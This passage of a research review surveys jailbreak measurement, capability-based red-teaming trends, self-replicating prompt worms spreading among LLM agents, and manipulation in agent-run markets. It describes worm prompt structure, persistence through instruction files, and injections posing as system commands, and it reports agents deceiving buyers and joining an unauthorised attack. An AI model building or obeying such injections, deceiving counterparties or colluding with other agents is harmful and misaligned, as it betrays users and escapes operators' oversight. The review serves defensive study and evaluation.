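The same problem affects much of the field. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that an "attack success rate" usually gives the share of goals that an attacker reached, not the share of attacks that worked. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* independent attempts is

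1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If each response independently has a *p* = 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *K* = 392 responses succeeds is 98%. The example comes from a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, with success rates of 89% and 31%. One method used the best of 392 responses per goal, while the other had only one response.

Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak and collected 50 replies to each, using a setting that makes the output very random. Their judge counted at least one reply as a success on 83% of the requests. In an earlier study with a different judge, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on this model with about 50 tries. Much of a jailbreak's apparent success can therefore come from repeated tries.

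Even within one experiment, the success rate can differ greatly depending on whether it is counted per test item or per individual prompt or reply. The attack in *AB jailbreaking* succeeded on 93% of test items but with 55.7% of the individual prompts. In the preprint by Hagendorff and colleagues, 3.1% of the replies in the Gemini 2.5 Flash data got the top score, compared with 71% of the items. The rate per reply understates the danger, because conversations begin harmlessly and an attacker may stop once the attack succeeds.

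The judge is another source of error. Let α be the true success rate, *h* the share of real jailbreaks that the judge catches, and *f* the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The expected reported rate is

*h*α + *f*(1 − α)

Suppose that attacks on each of two target models succeed half the time. On the first target, the judge counts 90% of the successful attacks and 30% of the failed ones as successes, so it reports a 60% success rate. On the second, it counts 76% and 16%, so it reports 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time in both cases, but the second target looks much safer.

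Real judges can be much worse. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), people who did not know the judges' verdicts reviewed 500 replies. For one small target model, they found harm in only 14% of the replies that the Granite judge had flagged as jailbreaks, compared with 79% of those flagged by the HarmBench judge. Results also depend on how harm is defined. When Hagendorff and colleagues applied another study's more lenient scale to the Gemini 2.5 Flash data, the share of top scores rose from 3.1% to 5.7%.

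### Do more capable models erode the safeguards of others?

Hagendorff and colleagues conclude more broadly that as models get better at reasoning and planning, they also get better at jailbreaking other models, so each new generation can weaken the safeguards of earlier ones. They call this *alignment regression*. Four attackers are too few to test this well, and one of them failed for reasons that had little to do with its general ability.

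In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test, with more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets. They first removed the safety training from 22 open-weight models so that none would refuse to attack. They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and calculated the share of 50 harmful requests on which an attacker succeeded within 25 tries.

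The attackers' average success rose almost in a straight line with their exam scores, which supports the claim that better models make better attackers. Success correlated most strongly with the social-science parts of the exam, perhaps because persuasion draws on similar abilities. But more capable models were also harder targets. What best predicted success was the gap between the two:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(*x*) = ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

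logit(success rate) ≈ 1.73 × gap − 0.79

Based on the median trend across the targets, an attacker that scores 80% on the exam should succeed on about 71% of requests against a target that scores 60%. The expected rate is about 8% if the scores are reversed and about 31% if they are equal.

This supports only part of the alignment regression claim. A company that keeps an old model in service becomes more exposed whenever someone releases a stronger open-weight model. But if new target models improve as fast as new attackers, the gap between them stays the same and safeguards do not decline overall.

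Safety training can also shift the curve. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their exam scores predicted, though later Llama models did not. Hagendorff and colleagues found similar differences between developers. Attacks succeeded on 33% of items against Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, and on 71% against the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, so neither age nor general ability explains the differences between targets.

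The pattern has exceptions among both attackers and targets. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* describes attackers with only a billion parameters that learned through reinforcement learning to jailbreak much larger models. Reasoning can make a target more vulnerable. Fortune (2025) reported an attack that hides harmful commands in a model's reasoning steps and succeeded more than 80% of the time in some tests.

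### Results on newer models

Most of the models targeted in the Hagendorff study are now old. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 attacks under the same conditions on ten models. The average success rate was 74.5% against GPT-4o and 29.5% against the newer GPT-5.1. Results varied widely between attacks. Six never worked on GPT-5.1, while one worked 94% of the time. The average against GPT-OSS-120B was only 9%, but one attack worked 82% of the time.

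*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three recent Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests, using open-weight models without safety training as attackers. In a tree search related to PAIR, the attacker tries several messages at once and develops the most promising ones. In one-shot persuasion, it rewrites the request once, without seeing the target's reaction. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judges, all from different companies, considered the reply harmful.

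| Target | Tree search, share of requests | Tree search, answered attempts only | One-shot persuasion, share of requests | One-shot persuasion, answered attempts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5.0% | 9.7% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.8% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 9.5% |

These rates are far below those for most of the 2025 targets, though the requests, attackers and judges all differed. The panel judged strictly, confirming only 15.5% of the successes that the scoring model had flagged in the PAIR attacks on Opus 4.8. Fixed tricks such as encoding the request or asking the model to play a character worked in at most 0.2% of attempts.

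Fable 5.1 was the newest of the three models and had the highest rates. Franco used a newer attacker against it than against the other two, so the target may have been weaker or the attacker stronger. Only a stronger attacker would be an example of what Hagendorff and colleagues call alignment regression. Franco thinks the attacker is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because a stronger one should have done better in every test, but the success rate of tree search on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% against Fable 5 to 5.5% against Fable 5.1. Nobody has repeated the Fable 5 test with the newer attacker.

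The attackers had only 27 and 32 billion parameters and were probably much less capable than their targets. The formula of Panfilov and colleagues predicts low success rates for such a gap, so the low rates do not measure how well these models would resist an equally capable attacker.

Rare successes also matter more when the target is capable. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models. Complicated jailbreaks can make a model worse at the task it has agreed to do. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance on average, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a strong model less useful to an attacker.

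### Using the same attacks to repair a model

A developer can run the loop before release and use the successful attacks to improve the model, as Perez and colleagues intended. They used the failures they found to identify training examples to remove, phrases to block and changes to the chatbot's written introduction. Automated attackers also produce far more tests than people can write, and Panfilov and colleagues expect human testers to become less effective as models become more capable than they are.

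Hagendorff and colleagues tried a defence that requires no retraining. They added a fixed instruction to every message the target received, telling it to refuse if anything earlier in the conversation had requested or built up to something harmful. With DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker and ten of the 70 items, only five of 900 messages drew a top-scoring reply. The average of the highest scores fell from 4.0 to 2.6. They did not measure how often the instruction made a target refuse harmless requests, which is the main drawback of such a defence.

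Repairs can also be uneven. Child-safety attacks succeeded less often against Fable 5.1, which Franco sees as evidence that targeted repairs work. Yet one-shot persuasion succeeded on 7.6% of all requests to that model, compared with 0.4% for its predecessor. A developer who tests only for the faults found in the last version would miss this increase, so Franco recommends repeating the full set of attacks for every release.

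## Instructions that spread from agent to agent

In the attacks described so far, the attacking system had to work on each target itself. A self-replicating prompt is an injected instruction that makes each agent that reads it pass it on to others, so the attacker only has to reach one agent.

### How an instruction copies itself

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, divide such a prompt into three parts. The first gets the model to treat the text as an order, as in a jailbreak. Another tells it to repeat the whole text in its output, and the rest sets a harmful task, such as collecting private data. Let *G* be the model, *x* the planted text, and *a* and *b* the ordinary text around it. The prompt replicates if

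*G*(*a* + *x* + *b*) = *a′* + *x* + *b′*

where *a′* and *b′* are whatever else the model writes, including the results of the harmful task. Since the output contains *x* again, it can have the same effect on the next model that reads it.

The copy still has to reach another agent. In a team, this happens whenever one agent forwards its output to the next. Many assistants also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a store of emails or documents for text relevant to the current task and adds it to the model's input. A stored copy can therefore enter a model's input weeks later, when a task involves the same subject. Instructions can also spread through shared files and memory, because any agent that opens them reads the instruction.

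A conventional computer worm exploits a bug in a program. Here every agent only reads, writes and sends messages, all of which its owner allows. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, argue that reading can therefore be more dangerous than writing, the reverse of the usual view in computer security. A note planted in a file does nothing until the agent reads it, but then it can influence what the agent does next.

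### Three laboratory studies from 2024

Cohen and colleagues tested a worm, an instruction that spreads from agent to agent, on email assistants. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used an image instead of text, and *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) studied how such instructions spread through teams of agents and simulated towns. None of these studies attacked a system in real use.

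| Study | Models | Simulated agents | Real deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Flash, with Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one test | 20 email assistants | 0 |
| Gu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP | 256 in most tests, up to one million | 0 |
| Lee and Tiwari | GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Small teams, and towns of 10 to 50 | 0 |

Cohen and colleagues named their worm Morris II, after the Morris worm, which spread across the internet in 1988. The figures here come from a revised version of the study. The first version used older models, which TechRadar's *Researchers create AI "worms" able to spread between systems* lists as Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA.

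The researchers built 20 mailboxes from a public collection of real emails from the company Enron. Each held 100 ordinary emails and one containing the worm. Before drafting an email, the assistant retrieved the most relevant messages from the mailbox. If the worm was among them, it contained instructions to add private details from the other messages to the draft, along with a copy of the worm, which the email would carry to a new mailbox. When the assistant retrieved 20 emails, the whole sequence worked for about 20% of replies and expanded drafts.

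The worm's success depended heavily on whether the assistant retrieved it. When the assistant retrieved 70% of the mailbox, it included a worm that opened with a paragraph about Enron 77.1% of the time, but one that opened with a friendly greeting only 19.5%. The test also favored the attacker, because the assistant read about a fifth of a very small mailbox for each draft. In a mailbox with thousands of emails, the worm would compete with far more emails for retrieval.

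In another test, Cohen and colleagues passed the worm along 50 chains of 20 mailboxes, this time always including it among the retrieved emails. It copied itself and collected data more than 90% of the time until the eleventh hop. By the twentieth, the rate had dropped to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other emails the model read. The rate also varied by model. With ten emails, it was still about 100% at the twentieth hop for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but 64% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

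Gu and colleagues gave each agent an album of up to ten images. In every round, half the agents questioned the other half in random pairs. The questioner chose an image from its album and asked about it, and the answerer saved the image in its own album. The researchers made small changes to one image so that an agent would choose it whatever the topic and any model that saw it would produce a particular harmful sentence. The software passed the image on, so the model did not have to copy anything.

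In the runs with 256 agents, one agent started with the image. Between 88% and 94% of agents had produced the harmful sentence by round 16, and more than 99% had by round 24. In the run with a million agents, nearly all had produced it before round 32, but that run started with the image in 1,024 albums to save computation. According to Gu and colleagues' formula, starting from a single agent would add about 14 rounds under ideal conditions.

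Written instructions infected no agents in Gu and colleagues' tests, but they worked well on the GPT models that Lee and Tiwari used. One likely reason is that such instructions spread only if the model copies them accurately, which stronger models do better. Lee and Tiwari found that GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 Turbo at recognising and ignoring the planted instruction. But when GPT-4o accepted the instruction, it copied and carried it out more reliably, and attacks on GPT-4o succeeded more often overall.

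Lee and Tiwari also compared the self-replicating prompt with an ordinary one that only told the first agent what to say to the second. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, the ordinary prompt rarely got past two agents, while the self-replicating one continued down the chain. But when all agents saw the full conversation and the task was to steal data, the ordinary prompt did better in larger teams, perhaps because the agents did not also have to copy a long text.

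In the simulated towns, agents talked in random pairs, and each recalled the three memories that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency. The instruction reached everyone in a town of 10 after 4.7 turns on average, and in a town of 50 after about 11. It spread this far only when the researchers added a sentence aimed at GPT-4o, which rated the importance of memories. The sentence raised the instruction's importance score from 1.94 to 10 out of 10. Without it, the instruction died out after three turns.

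### The spread equation

A simple equation from the study of infectious diseases explains why an infection can take over one town and disappear from another:

*p*(*t* + 1) = *p*(*t*) + β*p*(*t*)(1 − *p*(*t*)) − γ*p*(*t*)

- *p*(*t*) is the share of agents that carry the instruction in round *t*.
- β is the average number of agents that one carrier infects per round when all the others are clean.
- γ is the share of carriers that lose the instruction in each round, for example because newer memories replace it or someone deletes it.

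The factor 1 − *p*(*t*) is the chance that the agent a carrier reaches does not already have the instruction. An agent that has lost the instruction can receive it again.

At the start *p* is tiny, so 1 − *p* is almost 1 and the equation becomes *p*(*t* + 1) ≈ (1 + β − γ)*p*(*t*). The infection grows if β > γ. If β ≤ γ, the number of carriers falls every round, because the change per round, *p*(β − γ − β*p*), is negative for any *p* above zero.

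Growth stops when new infections equal losses:

β*p*(1 − *p*) = γ*p*, so 1 − *p* = γ/β and *p* = 1 − γ/β

If one of 1,000 agents carries the instruction, with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, the number of carriers at first grows by almost 40% per round. It levels off at a share of 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8, or 800 agents.

| Round | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 21 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents carrying the instruction | 1 | 5 | 28 | 136 | 460 | 538 | 743 | 795 |

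It takes 21 rounds to infect half the agents. After ten rounds there are only 28 carriers, so an operator who checked a few agents at random would probably miss the outbreak.

The equation describes averages, so it is unreliable when there are very few carriers. If a carrier has a 50% chance per round of infecting one other agent and a 10% chance per round of losing the instruction, about 11% of outbreaks that start with one agent die out by chance.

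Gu and colleagues use the same equation, except that only questioners can infect others, and only half the agents are questioners in any round. If β is the chance that a questioner infects its partner, the threshold becomes β > 2γ and the final level becomes 1 − 2γ/β.

The equation also shows how good a filter has to be. A filter that stops a share *f* of transmissions reduces β to (1 − *f*)β, and the outbreak dies out if *f* is at least 1 − γ/β, which is 80% in the example.

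### Who passes the instruction on

Real agents do not meet at random. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated personal assistants that have separate memories and never talk to each other, connected only by the files their users exchange. One assistant reads a report containing a planted instruction and stores the instruction in its memory. It later writes the instruction into a new document, which a colleague's assistant reads.

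Models often shorten or reword a text when they store it, which can destroy the instruction. In the main experiments, the attacker therefore also ran a web service that inserted a clean copy of the instruction into the documents it received. Assistants that followed the instruction sent new documents to this service before sharing them.

The researchers tested four models in 36 simulated settings with 3 to 12 assistants each. The attacker's goal, such as promoting a product or repeatedly running a program, ended up in the memory of 38% of assistants using GPT-5.6 Luna, 47% using Kimi-K2.6, 85% using GPT-OSS-120B and 98% using DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In simulations with 30 assistants, three of which received a planted file, the attack reached 60% to 80% of assistants using GPT-5.6 Luna and 90% to 100% of those using the two most vulnerable models.

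The number of infected assistants grew roughly linearly, by about one every two time steps, whereas the equation predicts exponential growth at the start. An assistant that read an infected file usually adopted the goal (69% to 100% of the time, depending on the model), but many files were clean. Early carriers infected between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, compared with β/γ = 5 in the worked example.

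Of the infected assistants, 53% infected no others, while the top 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. Each of the three biggest spreaders was the assistant whose files the most others read. An operator could therefore get much of the benefit of screening by checking the most widely shared files first.

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) show how an instruction's route affects the number of hops it makes between agents. They attacked OpenClaw, open-source software that runs a personal agent and connects it to chat services. They ran unmodified agents on an isolated test system with five language models. An attack counted as a success only if the agent stored the instruction, carried it out after a restart and passed it on. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, each allowing up to three attempts. The success rate ranged from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5.

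In chains of up to five hops, the instruction travelled 4.8 hops on average when agents recommended an infected add-on skill to each other, and 4.1 when they shared a link to a web page. In both cases, a fixed file carried the exact wording. When agents had to write out the instruction themselves, it became vaguer with each copy and travelled 3.0 hops on average.

### Persistence and recovery

In the equation, γ matters as much as β, and several common features of agents keep γ low. OpenClaw loads a file of standing instructions at the start of every session. Zhang and colleagues' attack wrote itself into that file and was still there after five restarts in all 90 trials that tested persistence. Some agents also check a file of pending tasks at regular intervals, and Zha and Wang found that an instruction in such a file can start spreading again without another message from the attacker.

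Shorter memories slow the spread. When Gu and colleagues reduced the album from ten images to two, new images soon pushed out the harmful one. At round 16, 44% to 56% of agents were producing the harmful sentence, compared with 78% to 90% with the larger album. The infection still reached 90% of agents, but it took about 23 rounds.

Clearing one agent's memory may not be a lasting fix if copies of the malicious instruction remain elsewhere. In one run reported in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a single document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and directly infected 14 of the 30 assistants. An assistant whose memory has been cleared can pick up the instruction again from such a file. Yang and colleagues name recovery as one of the main gaps in the defence of multi-agent systems. After agents have summarised a text or copied it into their plans, the operator must find and repair everything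 derived from it.

*Cowpox* (2025) proposes a cure that spreads the same way as the infection. The researchers designed a sample that agents pass on in place of the harmful image, and proved that it restores every infected agent if the conversations go on long enough. To use it, the operator must release a second self-spreading input into the system.

Zhang and colleagues estimated how well ordinary clean-up would contain an infection among 40,000 OpenClaw agents, about the number active at the time. If each agent contacts five others per round and operators clean 5% of infected agents, the infected share settles at 95% to 97%. If operators clean half, it settles at 37% to 58%. These figures come from a version of the spread equation rather than an observed outbreak. The calculation assumes that any agent can reach any other and that all agents use the same model.

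OpenClaw's existing sandbox setting worked much better. It runs the agent's tools in a temporary, isolated environment, so changes to the instruction file disappear when the session ends. No attack succeeded with the sandbox on. Blocking only the agent's ability to run commands stopped the harmful task, but agents still stored the instruction in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%. None of the 82 public configuration files the researchers could read had the sandbox switched on.

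### Has it happened outside the laboratory?

There is still no well-documented case of a self-replicating prompt spreading among agents in everyday use, but several events come close. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that while training its models against attacks, it had seen prompts emerge that copied themselves into emails, files and Slack messages. OpenAI observed no effects outside the simulated tools. The same paper mentions 506 posts with injected instructions that appeared within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but this figure does not show that any agent obeyed a post and passed it on.

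*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) surveys 36 prompt-injection incidents, including AgentHopper, a demonstration in which an instruction spread between AI coding assistants through code repositories. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a different kind of worm, which carries its own language model and uses it to break into computers.

In the 2026 incident at Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. This resembles an outbreak, but nobody is known to have planted an instruction. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, suggest that a few agents came up with the plan and others adopted it. They caution that nobody has established how so many agents found the same board. The agents may have communicated through a hidden channel, or they may have found the board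 independently.

Wu and colleagues tested one part of this explanation in 20 scenarios. Four agent set-ups did something prohibited in 0% to 5% of normal tasks. When the researchers gave them another model's half-finished harmful work and told them to continue it, the rate rose to between 40% and 95%. That was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when they asked for the same harmful action directly. However, the researchers inserted the work into the agents' own history, where it may have influenced them more than a message from an unknown sender would. They also did not test whether the agents would pass the harmful work on to other agents.

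### Identical agents, random contact and no filtering

The 2024 experiments may have made it too easy for instructions to spread. Most used identical agents, the agents in the largest simulations met at random, and nothing checked the messages between agents. Later work partly addresses this concern.

Attacks can spread between agents that use different models or frameworks. In one test by Gu and colleagues, half the agents used LLaVA-1.5 and half used InstructBLIP, and an image designed for both models infected almost all of them. Zha and Wang passed an instruction over three hops between different agent frameworks without adapting it to each one. Zhang and colleagues had to adapt their attack for another framework, Hermes Agent, where it succeeded in 57% of trials. The similar attack on OpenClaw succeeded in 91%.

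These tests cover only a few combinations. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, all assistants in a simulation used the same model, and the researchers developed a separate attack for each model. The attack on GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 development runs. They gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost. By then, about 20% of attacks were getting past the first assistant. A population with many different models would probably be harder to infect, but nobody has measured by how much.

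*Share-Borne AI Virus* also avoids random contact, since its assistants exchanged files as part of planned work. The infection spread more slowly but still reached most assistants in the larger simulations. However, the researchers designed the workflows themselves, and no study has yet used a record of who shares files with whom in a real company.

Filtering is the strongest part of the objection, because many defences worked well in tests:

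- Cohen and colleagues' filter looks for suspicious similarity between a model's input and output. It caught every worm in their main test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages.
- Lee and Tiwari labelled every message that came from another agent. The label alone reduced the attack's success by only 5%, but combined with special marks around the text it stopped every attack they tried.
- *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) used four defences in a system of six agents, and injection success fell from 31.2% to 4.2%.

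The last result is a fall of 87%, more than the 80% needed to end the outbreak in the worked example. The comparison is rough because a successful injection does not always lead to a new infection.

Most of these tests used attacks that were not designed to get past the defence, and a defence can do much worse against attacks that are. The special marks stopped every attack at first, even without the label, but 76% of attacks succeeded after Lee and Tiwari altered the planted text. Hermes Agent's scanner blocked every original version of Zhang and colleagues' attack, but the reworded versions passed without a warning. Rewording would not help against the sandbox, because it does not depend on recognising the attack, but an attacker might find a way out of it.

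## Agents that buy and bargain with other agents

A team of agents can, at least in principle, refuse instructions from strangers, but a shopping agent has to read messages from strangers because they are the sellers. Each seller's agent works for an owner who wants more money. Some of its influence is legitimate, since a better offer is supposed to change the buyer's choice, but the same messages can carry a false claim, a threat or a prompt injection.

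### Cheating in a simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which agents act for both customers and businesses. The smaller version had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 and 300. The businesses were fictional Mexican restaurants or home-improvement contractors. A customer's agent searches for businesses and sends them questions. The businesses' agents reply with offers, and the customer's agent decides which business to pay.

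Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. The researchers scored a purchase by

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. The value is twice the average price of the items, so a customer who wants an $11 dish values it at $22. A customer who pays $11 for it ends up $11 better off at a restaurant that meets every requirement, but $11 worse off if the restaurant lacks the required outdoor seating. When the agents started from the three best matches, several models, including GPT-4.1, came close to the highest possible total.

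The researchers then planted manipulative text in business descriptions and compared five tactics with an honest description:

- False credentials, such as a listing in the Michelin Guide.
- Social proof, meaning made-up reviews and a claim of 50,000 satisfied customers.
- Loss aversion, here a warning about food poisoning at nearby restaurants.
- A basic prompt injection, which posed as a system instruction to always choose this business.
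- A strong prompt injection, which declared an emergency, invented scandals about competitors and ordered agents not to contact them.

| Model | Credentials, social proof, loss aversion | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | The strong version diverted some payments |
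| GPT-4o | Some effect | All payments went to the cheating business |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Credentials and social proof raised payments | All payments went to the cheating business |
| Qwen3-4b | Credentials and social proof raised payments | All payments went to the cheating business |
| Qwen3-14b | Rarely managed to pay anyone | Rarely managed to pay anyone |

The result for GPT-4.1 is less certain than the others. A chart caption in *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's web summary of the study, contradicts the paper by describing GPT-4.1 as much more vulnerable than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

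All of these models are now old, and the attacks were crude. The planted text was fixed in advance, often in capital letters, and unlike in the jailbreaking studies, nobody revised it after a failure. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) also leaves adaptive attacks to later work, though its models resisted obvious attempts to exploit a contract.

The researchers came up with those false claims, but *Toolflation* (2026) suggests that seller agents will also invent false claims unprompted. Five models wrote and rewrote descriptions of software tools, and buyer agents chose a tool from the descriptions alone. The sellers' prompt did not mention rivals or honesty, yet over many rounds the descriptions accumulated claims that the tools' output did not support.

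Agents also cheat when their owners tell them to. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market with 100 agents and gave 20 of them different instructions for a week. Under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the deals those sellers agreed to went through even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than promised. When they were told to exploit other traders, the share rose to 33.4%, and to 55.5% for GPT-5.4. Average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly from items the sellers never had.

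### The advantage of answering first

A seller in Magentic Marketplace could win customers just by replying quickly. GPT-4o and Qwen3-4b accepted the first offer every time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 93.3% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 86.7% and GPT-OSS-20b 80%. The lowest rate was 60%, for GPT-4.1 when hiring contractors. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this preference for first offers gives the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

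The bias is clear, but its size is uncertain because the sample seems small. All these percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each model made about 15 choices. If so, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first offer 14 times (93.3%) and the third once (6.7%), and moving one choice from the first to the third would cut the ratio from 14 to 6.5.

Taking the first offer also does no harm if the others are no better. The study does not directly measure the loss from taking the first offer, but another of its experiments gives some evidence of one. When the researchers raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, customers' total utility fell for every model they tested, by 4.3% for GPT-4o and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents with more results contact more unsuitable businesses, receive poor offers early and accept them.

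Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured this kind of influence in money. They showed a model two matched products, added a persuasive sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase at that point is what the sentence is worth to the seller. Across seven models and 113,472 trials, six kinds of wording looked equally strong when prices were equal, each winning at least 95% of choices, but their values ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the product's price.

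Such influence is not always a bias, since "Chosen by over 10,000 customers" is useful information if it is true. But one of the most valuable sentences was "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", tested against a product whose description gave the same fact as a return rate of 1 in 10 buyers.

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) points out that biases vary far less among AI agents than among human shoppers, so a trick that works on one copy of a model is likely to work on the others. A shopping platform could discover by trial and error that selling the top positions raises its revenue, without anyone there knowing that the agents favour whatever is listed first.

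### When one agent bargains better than the other

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much money a weak negotiating agent loses for its owner. Nine models negotiated prices for electronics, vehicles and property. Both sides had the retail price, but only the seller had the wholesale cost and only the buyer had the budget figure.

The researchers paired DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, with itself and with three weaker models, then compared 39 purchases that every pairing completed. With DeepSeek-R1 on both sides, the payment figure was $1,423,090. It was $29,609 (about 2%) higher when GPT-3.5 was the buyer and $201,110 (14.1%) lower when GPT-3.5 was the seller. With the other two weaker models as sellers, it was about 7% to 8% lower.

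Zhu and colleagues describe the sellers' losses as lost profit, but the figures are percentages of the price. Profit fell by a larger percentage, because the seller still has to pay for the goods. If the goods cost the seller 80% of the usual price, a 14.1% lower price removes about 70% of the profit.

Some buyers exceeded their budgets, Qwen2.5-7B in 11.8% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 2.2%. Other buyers with generous budgets paid more than the retail price. In the conversations the researchers examined, the seller had often asked early how much the buyer could spend. The buyer answered, despite an instruction not to reveal its budget unless necessary, and the seller based its price on the answer.

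Newer models bargained differently in *Used Car Salesbots* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), which tested five, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on cheap household goods. If a buyer would pay at most $2 for a bag of rice and the seller would accept no less than $1, the two agents have a surplus of $1 to divide. Game theory predicts that an agent that knows both limits will get most of the surplus. In the experiment, however, the agent that did not know the other's limit got 58% to 70% of it, apparently because it opened with a demanding offer and the informed agent moved towards that offer.

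The informed agents were not honest, but they gained nothing from it. A judging model rated their honesty at 1.0 to 1.3 on a scale where 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true and 4 means fully helpful. Further training to maximise profit produced agents that were less honest and did get better deals.

Pressure can also backfire. GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes a competition in which agents designed by people from over 40 countries held more than 180,000 negotiations. Friendly agents did better than ruthless ones, partly because other agents walked away from the ruthless ones. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the seller applied pressure by begging for a quick sale. A buyer trained to bargain scored 0.70 for its results, compared with 0.38 for GPT-5.4, and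 training cut the share of deals over budget from 7.81% to 0.20%.

### Trials with real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) let AI agents trade people's actual belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each received $100 and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded for a week without consulting them and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

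However, the price gaps come from simulated deals over real belongings in those two versions. Everyone had an Opus agent in the only real version. Participants did not know which version was real when they rated the results. They scored Haiku's deals 4.06 for fairness and Opus's 4.05, on a scale where 4 is fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. A person with a weak agent may therefore not notice the loss.

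Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices or sales. In Anthropic's sequel, *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices traded books. Anthropic reran those markets dozens of times with other models and instructions, and the choice of model again mattered more than the instructions.

Nobody in either trial was trying to cheat. In the known cases where an AI trader lost real stock or money to manipulation, the manipulators were people. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how employees got an AI shopkeeper to sell tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal journalists talked an AI agent in their newsroom into giving away its whole stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

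### One bad purchase with three causes

An agent that overpays may be weak at bargaining, may have a bias that the seller triggered, or may have obeyed a planted instruction. A researcher cannot tell which from the price alone, but can find out by repeating the purchase and removing one possible cause at a time.

Suppose an agent is buying headphones that its owner values at $200, with a spending limit of $160 (all prices here are invented). An honest shop would sell them to a good bargainer for $100. A rival shop sells identical headphones, but its description includes a persuasive sentence and a hidden instruction to buy from it at any price. The agent pays the rival $160, its full limit.

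| Run | Seller | Price | Owner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original purchase | Rival | $160 | $40 |
| Without the hidden instruction | Rival | $121 | $79 |
| Also without the persuasive sentence | Honest shop | $110 | $90 |
| Also with a better bargainer | Honest shop | $100 | $100 |

The owner lost $60 compared with the best available deal. Of that, $39 came from obeying the instruction, $11 from the bias and $10 from weak bargaining. The $11 is a 10% premium over the honest shop's price, well within the range Buecheler and colleagues measured.

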